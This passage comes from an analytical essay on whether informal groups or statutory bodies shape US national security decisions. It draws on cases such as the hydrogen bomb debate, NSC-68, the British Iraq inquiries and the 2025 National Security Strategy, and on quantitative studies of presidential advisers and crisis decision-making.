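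The plan depends on a leader who wants to hear the argument, and one who has already decided gains little from it. The custodian also needs enough authority to make cabinet secretaries defend their views in front of each other, which is hard for an official who is not allowed to take a position himself. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, describes two opposite dangers among a president's advisers: too much conformity and destructive conflict. It finds that appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favored view, reduces conformity somewhat but is hard to do well.

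### What pulls the work back inside

Small groups can write policies they can't fund. Truman sent NSC-68 to the council for a cost estimate within days of receiving it, and Eisenhower's council spent many meetings on the annual budget. Even a council committee may struggle to control a department's money. Nixon created one to review the defense program, but the Congressional Research Service reports that his secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, opposed it and sharply limited its role.

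The law can also force drafters to involve more people. A president can sign an order that a few lawyers wrote, but only Congress can create a department or appropriate funds. Bush's aides planned the Department of Homeland Security in secret and then had to negotiate over the bill for five months.

Departments must also carry out the policy, and they can delay or dilute a plan they dislike. American Foreign Relations argues that Eisenhower used the council largely for this reason. Officials who had helped write a paper and heard it discussed would feel committed to the result. The meetings clearly had uses besides choosing a policy, but Eisenhower's council also settled disputed passages in his basic strategy with him in the chair. American Foreign Relations therefore goes too far when it claims that no president has ever made policy within the council's structure because policy was made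 in the Oval Office.

They also had costs. By Eisenhower's second term, department representatives dreaded the Planning Board, and arguments over phrases had replaced arguments over substance.

How much consent a leader needs depends on the policy. A naval blockade requires obedience from a fairly short chain of command. A long military build-up requires money every year and cooperation from people who will remain after the drafters leave. We should therefore expect small groups to keep control of short operations and to lose some of it over long programs.

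### A smaller staff and the strategy of December 2025

In his second term, Donald Trump has reportedly cut the NSC staff by more than half, and in December 2025 he issued a new National Security Strategy. The strategy was not a response to a sudden crisis, so a need for speed is unlikely to explain how the administration wrote it.

In *Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher et al., 2026), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explains that many people usually write national security strategies, and their search for consensus makes the documents dull and removes controversial ideas, including some that the government later adopts. He writes that one man, Michael Anton, reportedly wrote most of the 2025 strategy.

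Michael Anton directed policy planning at the State Department, the job Nitze held in 1950, but left in September, before the strategy came out. emptywheel's *Michael Anton and the Secret National Security Strategy* (2025) quotes Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, who suggests that Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, may have finished the document or overseen its completion. Freedman thought the document "betrays little evidence of consultation". It had 33 pages, down from 70 in its predecessor. These attributions rest on press reports and the style of the text, so Anton's part is likely, but Miller's is closer to a guess.

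The White House also released the strategy quietly. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, *Understanding President Trump's National Security Strategy*, a former Biden official noted that it came out late on a Thursday night in December but was dated November. Trump gave a speech to launch his 2017 strategy, and Biden's national security adviser gave one in 2022. The quiet release may mean that few senior officials felt the document was theirs, though the White House could have had other reasons.

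The Carnegie scholars disagree about how much the text gained from having so few authors. Acton dislikes its vision but finds the text relatively detailed and largely coherent. Frances Brown, who studies Africa, finds it hard to see an overall logic. She points out that the strategy calls for resolving African conflicts after the administration had closed its foreign aid agency and the State Department's conflict bureau. It also calls for more trade with Africa, although the administration had ended the program Trump created for that purpose in his first term. Evan Feigenbaum, an Asia specialist, was surprised that the strategy never mentions North Korea.

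Interagency clearance often catches gaps like these. Here, however, the bureau best placed to point out the problem with African conflicts no longer existed.

The smaller NSC staff may not fully explain the lack of consultation, although the pattern resembles Truman's first years. This administration prefers to work from the top down, so it might have avoided consultation even with a larger staff. Trump's personal taste is not a sufficient explanation either. His 2017 strategy was much more conventional, although he had different advisers then.

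Acton expects the lack of consultation to reduce support for the strategy within the administration, and thinks it as likely to be forgotten as to prove foundational. The first evidence seems to suggest otherwise. Less than a month after the release, the United States seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, which Acton reads as a sign that the administration was carrying out the document's plans for the Western Hemisphere. But the president could order that operation through the military, whereas replacing aid to Africa with trade would take several departments years of work, so a lack of support would do more damage to that plan.

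## Do formal bodies lead to better decisions or more influence?

Several studies of multiple crises find that careful procedure is associated with better outcomes, but they do not show that standing councils make better decisions than ad hoc groups. The evidence on influence is also mixed. Departments draft most executive orders and have blocked many others, but some temporary commissions have changed policy after a crisis.

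A body can do well by one standard and badly by another. *Authorship* means drafting the document, *influence* means changing what the government does, and *quality* means how well a decision serves the country's aims. The lawyers who drafted the 2001 order on military commissions had authorship and influence, but the Supreme Court later ruled against the commission system they designed.

### Who drafts presidential orders

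Executive orders are well suited to counting drafters because presidents have issued thousands of them and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, keeps files on their development. Rudalevige's *By Executive Order* uses these files, presidential libraries and interviews to trace where orders came from. According to *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a law professor's discussion of the book in Notice & Comment, Rudalevige randomly sampled 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued between 1937 and 2004.

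Departments and agencies did most of the drafting for about six in ten of these orders. Between 44% and 49% came almost entirely from agencies outside the Executive Office of the President. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the agencies' majority.

Orders that began in the White House also went through extensive review and negotiation. The median order took 33 days and the average was 76, because a few took years. Rudalevige also found 237 drafts that presidents never issued. The most common reason was opposition from the bureaucracy, which stopped 37.1%, or about 88. These drafts are better evidence of influence than the issued orders because they show objections that changed the result. An agency that drafts an order may only be writing down what the president wants.

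The 2001 order was unusual by this standard because its drafters avoided the review that even White House orders normally receive. But strategy papers are not executive orders and may be drafted differently. *Overlooked Orders* (Galvin 2024) describes national security directives, a separate instrument that presidents issue through the National Security Council and have increasingly used for domestic and economic policy too. We cannot learn from Rudalevige's sample who writes these directives.

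It also doesn't separate standing bodies from temporary ones, so an order from a permanent agency office and one from a task force of agency officials could both count as agency work. The 237 drafts include only proposals that got far enough to leave a file, which excludes any idea that officials dropped before then because they expected a fight.

### Which commissions get results

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama examined the influence of all 51 national security advisory panels that reported between 1981 and 2006. In his statistical tests, panels were more likely to influence policy if they were a response to a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, or if they had a fairly narrow mandate.

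*Crises, Commissions, and Reform* argues that a crisis creates demand for reform, but politicians may still disagree about which reform to adopt. A panel with credibility in both parties gives them one proposal to unite behind. Presidents can also benefit, because these reforms often centralize policy and so give them more power over agencies.

The Hart–Rudman commission, which proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, shows how much timing matters. Tama recounts that when its report came out, the *New York Times* published no articles about it, and George W. Bush and Dick Cheney declined to be briefed. Less than two years later, after the attacks of 11 September made the subject urgent, Congress created a homeland security department.

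This case also shows why influence is hard to measure. Congress might have created a department without the commission's report. Governments usually change something after a disaster, and a panel whose advice resembles the change can look more influential than it was. The commission also began its work before the attacks, so the case does not directly support Tama's finding about panels formed after a crisis.

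The finding about executive panels has a similar problem. A president who appoints a panel may already want the reform it recommends, whereas Congress may create one because the president is resisting. Bush rejected the main diplomatic proposal of the Iraq Study Group, which members of Congress had promoted. But presidents also create panels for other reasons. Tama describes Bush's reason for creating the Robb–Silberman commission on intelligence in 2004 as deeply political, and expectations for its effect on policy were low.

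Fifty-one panels are also a small sample for separating the effects of three conditions that may occur together. Even so, Dahl (2012), who had generally believed that commissions rarely change policy, wrote in *H-Diplo Roundtable Reviews* of being "at least partly convinced" by Tama's work that they do. *Fixing the national security state*, a study of the 9/11 Commission, is more cautious, because governments sometimes accept a panel's conclusions without adopting its reforms.

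Tama compared temporary panels with each other, so we can't tell from his results whether a standing council would have had more influence. We also can't tell from them whether the advice was good.

### Whose advice changes the president's decisions

Council members can also influence policy by persuading the president in meetings. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied whether hawkish advisers, who are more inclined to favor force, lead presidents to act more aggressively. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, of which 791 were formal National Security Council meetings and 1,894 were informal.

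The researchers could not survey the 1,134 people who spoke at these meetings, so they estimated each person's hawkishness from biographical facts such as party, education and military experience. A Cold War survey of American foreign policy leaders had collected the same facts, along with answers to fifteen questions about issues such as using force against communism. The researchers trained a statistical model on the survey and applied it to the meeting participants. The resulting scores are imprecise for individuals, but they do not depend on what someone said in a meeting or on what happened afterwards.

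Research assistants then identified 950 decisions toward adversaries. They classified 702 as conflictual (such as threats or the use of force) and 248 as cooperative.

In a random sample of 258 meetings, presidents asked for information or opinions in about a third of their contributions, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th.

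The advice also seems to have affected decisions. The researchers averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. Going from the least to the most hawkish group raised the predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting from 0.14 to 0.42. Going from the least to the most hawkish president raised it only from 0.26 to 0.28, though eight presidents are too few to settle how much a president's own hawkishness matters. Both comparisons are between extremes, so replacing one or two advisers would usually matter much less.

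Jost and colleagues tested whether presidents simply chose advisers who agreed with them. They found at least five times as much variation in hawkishness within administrations as between them, which would be surprising if hawkish presidents hired only hawks. They also controlled for the subjects discussed. Without using the meetings, they again found a relationship when they compared senior advisers' hawkishness each month with the number of military disputes that began. These checks make selection a weaker explanation, but they cannot rule out that a president invites hawks because he is already thinking about force.

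The study included formality as a control variable. With the other factors held constant, formal council meetings produced about twice as many conflictual decisions as informal ones. This doesn't show that a formal setting makes presidents more aggressive, because they may bring a question to the council when they are ready to decide it, and note-takers at formal meetings may record decisions more carefully. Dwight Eisenhower, who used the council heavily, also accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions.

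The researchers left out meetings that the president did not attend, so their data exclude the group that drafted NSC-68 and the October 1962 sessions where advisers prepared options on Cuba without John F. Kennedy. The data show whose advice a president heard, but not who removed options before they reached him.

An adviser's views may matter more for influence than a formal seat. In a talk on related work, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Schub reported that hawks tend to win because others, especially conservative leaders, defer to them. More experience or better social connections did not give advisers more influence.

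There is some evidence that the way a president organizes advisers also matters. Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, coded every American case in a large international dataset of crises. Advisory structure, the leader's traits and domestic politics all helped to explain how severe American violence was, even after they controlled for factors such as the balance of power. Like the study on meetings, this one does not measure the quality of decisions, since a more violent response is not necessarily a worse one.

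### Does careful procedure produce better outcomes?

The best-known attempt to measure quality is by Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, who studied how presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of bad procedure:

- considering too few alternatives;
- neglecting some of the objectives at stake;
- ignoring the risks of the favored option;
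- searching poorly for information;
- interpreting information to suit a preference;
- failing to reconsider rejected options;
- making no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for what might go wrong.

Outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. With only 19 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

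Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented case in the study. He argued that new evidence made the study's sources on the crisis look incomplete, and he questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek and colleagues replied in the same issue. The dispute is a problem for the whole approach because judgments about less familiar crises may be even less secure.

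In a larger study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow reached a similar result. They coded 31 decisions from between 1975 and 1993 and used 21 experts' ratings of the outcomes. The group's structure and handling of information were both related to outcomes for national interests and the level of conflict. The situation, which might include its stress or urgency, mattered very little. Their 2010 book extended the work to 39 cases and examined the decision to invade Iraq in detail.

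These studies support careful procedure, but none of the seven symptoms concerns whether a body is permanent or has a legal basis. An ad hoc group can compare options more thoroughly than a statutory council.

In 1975, Shapiro and Gilbert directly compared established and ad hoc groups in *Crisis Management: Psychological and Sociological Factors in Decision-Making*, a review of more than a hundred studies for the Pentagon's research agency. They concluded that established groups perform better and should handle crises. They based the comparison on 1966 research by Hall and Williams, which found that when members disagreed, established groups came up with new proposals and made more accurate decisions, while ad hoc groups compromised between existing proposals and became slightly less accurate.

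This evidence supports the critics of ad hoc groups, but it comes from a single source, and Shapiro and Gilbert normally wanted at least two studies before calling a finding well supported. They also cite research in which low-status members were more willing to disagree in ad hoc groups, perhaps because they had less to lose.

An "established" group also means people who are used to working together, which is different from a council that exists in law. An informal circle that meets every week may have much more of this advantage than a statutory council whose members rarely meet. This finding fits McGeorge Bundy's explanation for the Bay of Pigs, that the new president and his advisers hardly knew one another.

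### Institutions across countries

American cases cannot show much about institutions, because most of them involve the same council under the same law. Tyler Jost, who led the study of presidential meetings, has also compared countries. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises*, distinguishes three systems:

- In an *integrated* system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can easily get information to the leader, and they can see and challenge each other's claims.
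- In a *siloed* system, information reaches the leader but the bureaucracies share little with each other.
- In a *fragmented* system, the leader gets little information from the bureaucracies and little argument between them.

A separate article by Jost tests this theory with data on countries worldwide from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions were less likely to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their goals. He uses China's decisions before its 1979 war with Vietnam to show how poor information can lead to such a failure.

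This is probably the best evidence that institutions affect the quality of decisions, since it covers many governments over seven decades. But it concerns crises that leaders choose to start, and a council responding to a surprise attack faces a different problem. It also suggests that legal permanence is not enough, because an act of Congress that puts the secretaries of state and defense on the same council cannot make them share what they know.

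Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* also explains why many leaders avoid the better system. Well-informed, well-connected officials can give good advice, but they can also use their position to punish the leader. Leaders who worry about this may accept worse information in return for political safety.

### Why the comparisons can mislead

Insecure leaders may avoid integrated institutions and also take more risks abroad, for example to look strong at home. Weak institutions and lost wars would then appear together even if the institutions did not cause the defeats. Researchers can control for differences between leaders only when they can measure them, and a leader's private fear of his generals is hard to measure.

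Leaders also choose a procedure for each problem. Rosenblum explains in *Pluralizing the Executive* that Rudalevige compares a president, who can have an order drafted in the White House or by an agency, to a company that can make a product or buy it from a supplier. Presidents presumably make this choice differently for different subjects, so differences between White House orders and agency orders may come from the subject rather than the drafter.

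Suppose a government faces 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. It gets a good outcome on 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, whichever procedure it uses. It sends most of the easy problems to a formal council and most of the hard ones to informal groups:

| | Good outcomes with the council | Good outcomes with informal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| Hard problems | 4 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
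| All problems | 49 of 60 (82%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |

In this example, the council appears far more successful even though procedure has no effect. Eisenhower's habit of handling crises in small meetings was somewhat similar. If a government instead saved its hardest problems for the council, the same comparison would make the council look worse than it was. Schafer and Crichlow tested for differences between situations and found little effect. That is somewhat reassuring, but their measures may have missed what made a problem difficult.

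Hindsight is also a problem, because Schafer and Crichlow coded each decision from case studies whose writers generally knew how it had turned out. Historians look for warnings that nobody discussed when a decision fails, but they may not notice that the same group ignored a similar warning before a success. Both teams had separate experts rate the outcomes, but this does not solve the problem, because the descriptions of the process may already be biased. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving coders only documents written before the outcome was known.

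Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers, not leaders, assign the procedure. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct several psychological biases that can make people favor conflict. Groups were about as biased as individuals, and it made little difference whether one member was in charge or all were equal. But a short exercise cannot reproduce months of argument between departments with their own staffs and budgets, so the study is better evidence about how people reason than about how councils work.

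### What the British inquiries found

Two British inquiries into the 2003 Iraq war made the best-known official case against informal decision-making. One, led by Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons and reported in July 2004. His committee found that a small circle around the prime minister, Tony Blair, had shaped policy in meetings outside the cabinet committees. Officials had written good papers, but the cabinet did not discuss them, so most ministers relied on what Blair and a few colleagues told them. The committee feared that this informality had reduced the scope for "informed collective political judgement".

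Sir John Chilcot's much broader inquiry reported in July 2016. It identified several points before the invasion when ministers should have discussed the options together, using advice that senior officials had agreed across departments. Chilcot accepted that a small group of ministers could have done this without a standing committee. His main complaint was that ministers lacked shared papers and a real chance to challenge the policy.

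Blair said in 2016 that the criticisms of planning and process were serious and needed answers, but he defended the decision to go to war. His former chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, had argued in his 2010 book *The New Machiavelli* that a full cabinet is too large to settle difficult questions and that earlier prime ministers had also relied on small groups. Both men were defending their own work, and Butler also had reason to think well of the older system because he had helped run it for years.

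Powell is right that small meetings were nothing new, but that does not answer the complaint that ministers had not seen the papers. The inquiries convincingly show that the process left out useful information and argument, though they cannot show that a formal committee would have prevented the war. Most of the cabinet supported the invasion, and so did the House of Commons. The United States had a statutory council with a large professional staff and still went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have. Jost and colleagues point out that Bush's advisers were already convinced that the weapons existed and told intelligence officers to look for signs of them.

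The case for more formality is stronger for the occupation of Iraq than for the decision to invade. Several British departments had to prepare for the occupation together, and the Chilcot inquiry found that Blair had not put a minister clearly in charge of the planning. A committee with authority over those departments could have noticed the gap and filled it. But American planning for the occupation was also poor, even though the United States had a National Security Council.

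## What happened when statutory bodies met the crises they were built for?

Each of the four bodies below was created by law to handle one technology or one kind of emergency, and none wrote the text that settled the main decision. Some still affected policy. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb, but their opposition led to three months of debate and helped bring about the review that produced NSC-68.

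| Body | Legal duty | Shock | What carried the main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee (1946 law) | Advise the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters | Soviet atomic test, 1949 | A State Department paper, approved by a three-man committee |
| National Security Resources Board (1947 law) | Advise the president on mobilizing industry and civilians | Korean War, 1950 | A new office created by executive order |
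| National Aeronautics and Space Council (1958 law) | Advise the president on space policy and on who should do what | First human spaceflight, 1961 | A joint report by the space agency and the Defense Department |
| Israel's National Security Staff (2008 law) | Prepare the prime minister's and cabinet's security decisions | Hamas attack, 2023 | A war cabinet created by a political agreement |

### A weekend report on the hydrogen bomb

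Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 to put atomic weapons and research under civilian control. A five-member commission ran the program. The act also created the General Advisory Committee, made up of nine civilians appointed by the president, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives. The commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed".

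The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some officials to look for a bigger weapon. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, told the president in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) that he believed he had started the debate with a memorandum to his colleagues. He wanted a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were already promoting the idea to generals and members of Congress.

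*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, follows what happened next almost day by day. The commission asked its advisers broadly what it should start or stop doing for the common defense. It also asked whether the country would ever use the Super and how the weapon's military worth would compare with that of existing bombs.

The committee met from 28 to 30 October under its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer. It heard from diplomats, physicists and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose chairman, Omar Bradley, said the weapon's main advantage would be psychological. The commission's general manager had doubted that one weekend would be enough and suggested a panel that could work for several weeks. But Oppenheimer and the committee's secretary, John Manley, began writing after lunch on Sunday, and by three o'clock the report and two separate statements by members were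 complete. The committee wrote its report without any department's clearance.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave several reasons for its advice:

- Nobody knew whether the Super would work, and no experiment short of a full test could settle it. The members still put the chance of success within five years at better than even, given an imaginative effort.
- The design would probably need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that had to be made in reactors.
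- Once the weapon worked, adding cheap deuterium would make it as large as anyone could deliver. It could not be confined to military targets, so it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further.
- If the Soviet Union built and used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.
- By holding back, the United States might set an example that limited future wars.

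The claim about military value rests partly on how blast damage scales with energy. The damaged area grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds. A bomb with 100 times the energy damages about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy damages 100 times the area, which closely matches the committee's own range of 20 to 100 times. Several smaller bombs can therefore destroy as much ground as one large bomb with the same total energy, and the committee was unsure which would be cheaper.

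The members were not against atomic weapons. They also recommended studies of how to produce more bomb material, greater efforts on battlefield weapons and a new reactor.

The committee's members disagreed about how firm a refusal should be. Six said the United States should never produce the Super. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Hewlett and Duncan note that the two did not say what to do if others refused. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he would need good arguments before recommending against the program, and it is unclear whether Oppenheimer showed the others this letter. The committee's unanimous advice therefore came from eight members, who agreed only on avoiding an all-out effort for the time being.

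The majority opposed the program itself, though people often describe the advice as opposition only to a "crash" program. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked him whether the majority's statement had opposed only a crash program. He answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*.

Whether the advice was good is still disputed. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concluded that it was basically correct. His judgment carries some weight because he had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which worked on such bombs. But Paul Nitze said in the 1993 lecture reprinted by Drew that the Soviet Union had begun developing its own hydrogen bomb three months before Truman decided. If so, American restraint was unlikely to have prevented a Soviet bomb, which undercuts the committee's hope of leading by example but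 not its claim that existing bombs could deter a Soviet Super. The committee's technical forecast held up well, since the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, though with a different design from the one the committee had discussed.

### The commission splits

The advisers reported to the commission, not to the president. The commissioners split three to two in the memorandum they sent Truman on 9 November. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, explained that the commission normally decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but considered this one too far-reaching to decide alone. The chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended against developing the bomb at that time, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed.

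Lilienthal had proposed that the commissioners report their differences instead of seeking a position they could all accept. This was honest, and it gave the president a clearer choice than a compromise would have. But it left the agency legally responsible for atomic weapons with no single recommendation to defend when others disagreed.

Hewlett and Duncan criticize the scientists and some of the commissioners. They argue that these advisers gave up the protection from political attack that technical advisers enjoy when they opposed the Super on more than technical grounds. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the Joint Committee, said that Oppenheimer's group had gone far beyond its competence. The law gave his objection some support, since it described a scientific and technical committee. But the commission had asked whether the country would use the weapon, which nobody could answer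 from physics alone. Bradley and the Joint Chiefs also gave views on morality and diplomacy, and nobody on the Joint Committee seems to have told them to stay with military matters.

### Three men and a State Department draft

On 18 November Truman told Lilienthal that he was referring the question to a special committee of the National Security Council. Its members were Secretary of State Acheson, Secretary of Defense Johnson and Lilienthal. Truman had first formed it that summer, "within the framework of the Council", to examine a plan for making more atomic weapons. In his letter, published by the Office of the Historian, he said he wanted to weigh the plan against the country's total defense needs and foreign policy.

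The 1947 act did not make the head of the Atomic Energy Commission a council member. The special committee brought Lilienthal, who held that post, into the discussion but did not give him information. In the summer, the Defense Department alone had concluded that more weapons were necessary, and the other two agencies never saw its evidence. The same thing happened in the winter, when Robert LeBaron, Johnson's representative in the staff group, asked the commission for technical data but supplied almost nothing on how the military would use the weapon.

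Some of the commission's staff tried to fill the gap. Paul Fine estimated that an all-out effort would take at least three years and slow the development of lighter atomic bombs. Producing enough tritium even for tests by 1952 might require $150 million worth of new reactors. He also concluded that unless the new bombs were very large, they would destroy barely more area than atomic bombs made with the same materials and facilities. He doubted there were enough targets for the very large ones.

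The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued that hydrogen bombs would use ore more efficiently at high energies. Fine also thought that size made the difference. The dispute was about targets, and McMahon had a reasonable answer. He wrote to Truman that even a few suitable targets would justify the weapon, since each hydrogen bomb would free several atomic bombs for use elsewhere. A proper study by the Defense Department might have settled the question. But the Joint Chiefs gave more weight to the claim that it "would be intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, which made the exact number of targets much less important to anyone who accepted it.

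Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met on 22 December to discuss the Super. Lilienthal wanted to talk about international control and the direction of American policy. Johnson and LeBaron insisted that the decision was purely technical, and the meeting ended without a conclusion. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a rebuttal of the General Advisory Committee's views. When Lilienthal asked to show it to Oppenheimer and his colleagues, Truman's staff replied that the president regarded it as confidential advice. The committee therefore could not answer the main criticism of its report.

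The other body created by the 1946 act, the Joint Committee, was pressing in the opposite direction. Its members had visited the laboratories in the autumn and come back enthusiastic. In January they heard from Bradley and LeBaron, and by the end of the month they were drafting a recommendation to Truman. They also had means of influence that the scientists lacked, such as calling hearings and influencing appropriations. By then, a senator's remark on television in November and newspaper reports in January had made the secret debate public. Congress had created advocates on both sides of the hydrogen bomb decision, so the outcome was not simply a statutory body losing to an informal one.

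A working group under R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote the paper that Truman approved. It proposed that the commission find out whether the weapon was feasible, that the Defense Department work on ways to deliver it, and that Truman postpone any decision on producing it in quantity. It also proposed a full review of national policy. Nitze claimed to have written the part about the review, which is consistent with this account if he supplied that part and Arneson's group drafted the rest.

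The special committee met on the morning of 31 January to approve it. To save time, Acheson read out only the conclusions. Johnson asked him to delete the clause postponing the decision on production, and Acheson agreed, which removed a restraint on the program. Johnson also had the public announcement shortened. Lilienthal obtained only two small changes, both to the wording of the announcement, one of which made clear that the work would continue something already under way.

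Lilienthal then said that the country relied completely on weapons of mass destruction, and that the government should examine this weakness before building a larger weapon. Acheson largely agreed but thought that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. The three men went to the White House at about 12:35 and had left by 12:45. Truman told them that he had no choice but to go ahead. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

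### What the scientists changed

At the same meeting, the three men discussed who should carry out the policy review. Acheson's draft left out the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, although the review was partly a response to Lilienthal, who held that post. Acheson gave three reasons: working with a five-member commission would be difficult, its chairman did not rank as a department head, and the law required the commission to keep the Joint Committee informed. Lilienthal accepted the first two and did not contest the third.

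Those reasons all came from how Congress had designed the commission. It had five members so that no single official would control atomic energy, and it reported to Congress so that secrecy would not prevent oversight. These protections were sensible, but they made the commission an awkward partner in a confidential review. Smyth still advised on the NSC-68 drafts as one of their outside readers, a much weaker position than writing them.

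The main effect of the scientists' opposition was to force a wider debate. Lilienthal reminded Acheson in January that if the commission had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the larger questions. He was probably right, since the Defense Department had shown no wish to consider them. Nitze said in his lecture that the drafters of the review that followed expected the net benefit of American nuclear forces to decline toward zero in the long run, and so gave priority to conventional forces. This addressed part of Lilienthal's complaint, since he had wanted less dependence on nuclear weapons, but he had not wanted a huge military build-up.

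The advisers may also have helped moderate the first stage of the program. Truman's letter to Lilienthal left the commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work together. On the afternoon of the decision, Smyth persuaded members of the Joint Committee that Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, was already planning about as much as it could manage in 1950. But the Joint Chiefs had also seen no need for a crash program, so the laboratory's limits may have mattered more than the October report.

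The special committee, an improvised group of three, became a regular channel for advice after the decision, though no law required it. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster, as acting secretary of defense, later asked for the committee to reconsider the pace of the work. *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) shows that by September 1952 officials understood that Truman wanted the committee's advice before any decision on the main production goals for atomic weapons or on their deployment or use.

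### The mobilization board that did not run the mobilization

Congress created the National Security Resources Board in the same 1947 act as the National Security Council. It remembered how long the United States had taken to convert its factories during the Second World War, and wanted someone to plan the next conversion in peacetime. The board was to advise the president on coordinating military, industrial and civilian mobilization. It had a full-time chairman, and its other members were department heads.

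The law did not settle who would direct a mobilization once it began. Arthur Hill, the first chairman of the National Security Resources Board, wanted more authority over the departments, but Truman insisted that the board remain an advisory staff. After Hill left in 1948, the Senate did not approve Truman's choice of successor, and one of the president's assistants ran the board temporarily. The board had no permanent chairman until Stuart Symington took the job in April 1950. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Symington had resigned as secretary of the air force because he no longer wanted to be responsible for an underfunded service.

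North Korea invaded the South two months later. The board was built for such a crisis, but much of its planning assumed a total war like World War II. Korea required a partial mobilization, in which the government had to expand arms production while most of the economy kept serving civilians. In September, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which let the president direct materials to military orders, make loans to expand production, and control prices and wages. Truman gave most of these powers to existing departments and told Symington to coordinate them.

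The arrangement lasted about three months. On 16 December, the day he declared a national emergency, Truman created the Office of Defense Mobilization by executive order and put Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge. Wilson was to direct and control the mobilization for the president, whereas the board could only advise and coordinate. The board formally existed until 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower abolished it and gave its remaining functions to a new mobilization office. He used a law that let presidents reorganize agencies unless Congress objected, so a president could abolish even a statutory body without a new act of Congress.

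Truman had reasons to start again, since an executive order was quick and Wilson could begin without inheriting the board's disputes with the departments. Truman could also have asked Congress to strengthen the board, but he had opposed a stronger one in 1948 and was partly responsible for its weakness in December 1950.

The board had more success with civil defense, the protection of civilians against attack, than with industry. In September 1950 it published a plan that made states and cities mainly responsible, with the federal government guiding and supporting them. Truman set up a civil defense agency by executive order in December, and the law that Congress passed in January 1951 divided responsibility the same way. The board's greater success here may be because no powerful department wanted the job.

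### Was the Space Council a real channel to the Moon?

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, a response to Sputnik, created both the civilian space agency, NASA, and the National Aeronautics and Space Council. The president chaired the council, whose members included the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. It was supposed to advise him on a complete space program, on which agency should do what, and on cooperation between NASA and the military.

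Eisenhower did not think he needed the National Aeronautics and Space Council. He used it little and asked Congress in 1960 to abolish it, but the Senate, where Lyndon Johnson was majority leader, did not act on the bill. John F. Kennedy decided to keep the council and let Johnson, now his vice president, run it. That required changing the law, and the change was still unfinished when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961.

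Two days later Kennedy discussed the American options with a few advisers at the White House. On 20 April he sent Johnson a one-page memorandum asking him "as Chairman of the Space Council" to survey the whole program. He wanted to know whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in space, a flight around the Moon or a landing on it, and whether some other project might produce dramatic results. He also asked how much it would cost, which kinds of rocket to emphasize, and whether people were working on existing programs 24 hours a day. Johnson did not legally become chairman until Kennedy signed the amended act on 25 April.

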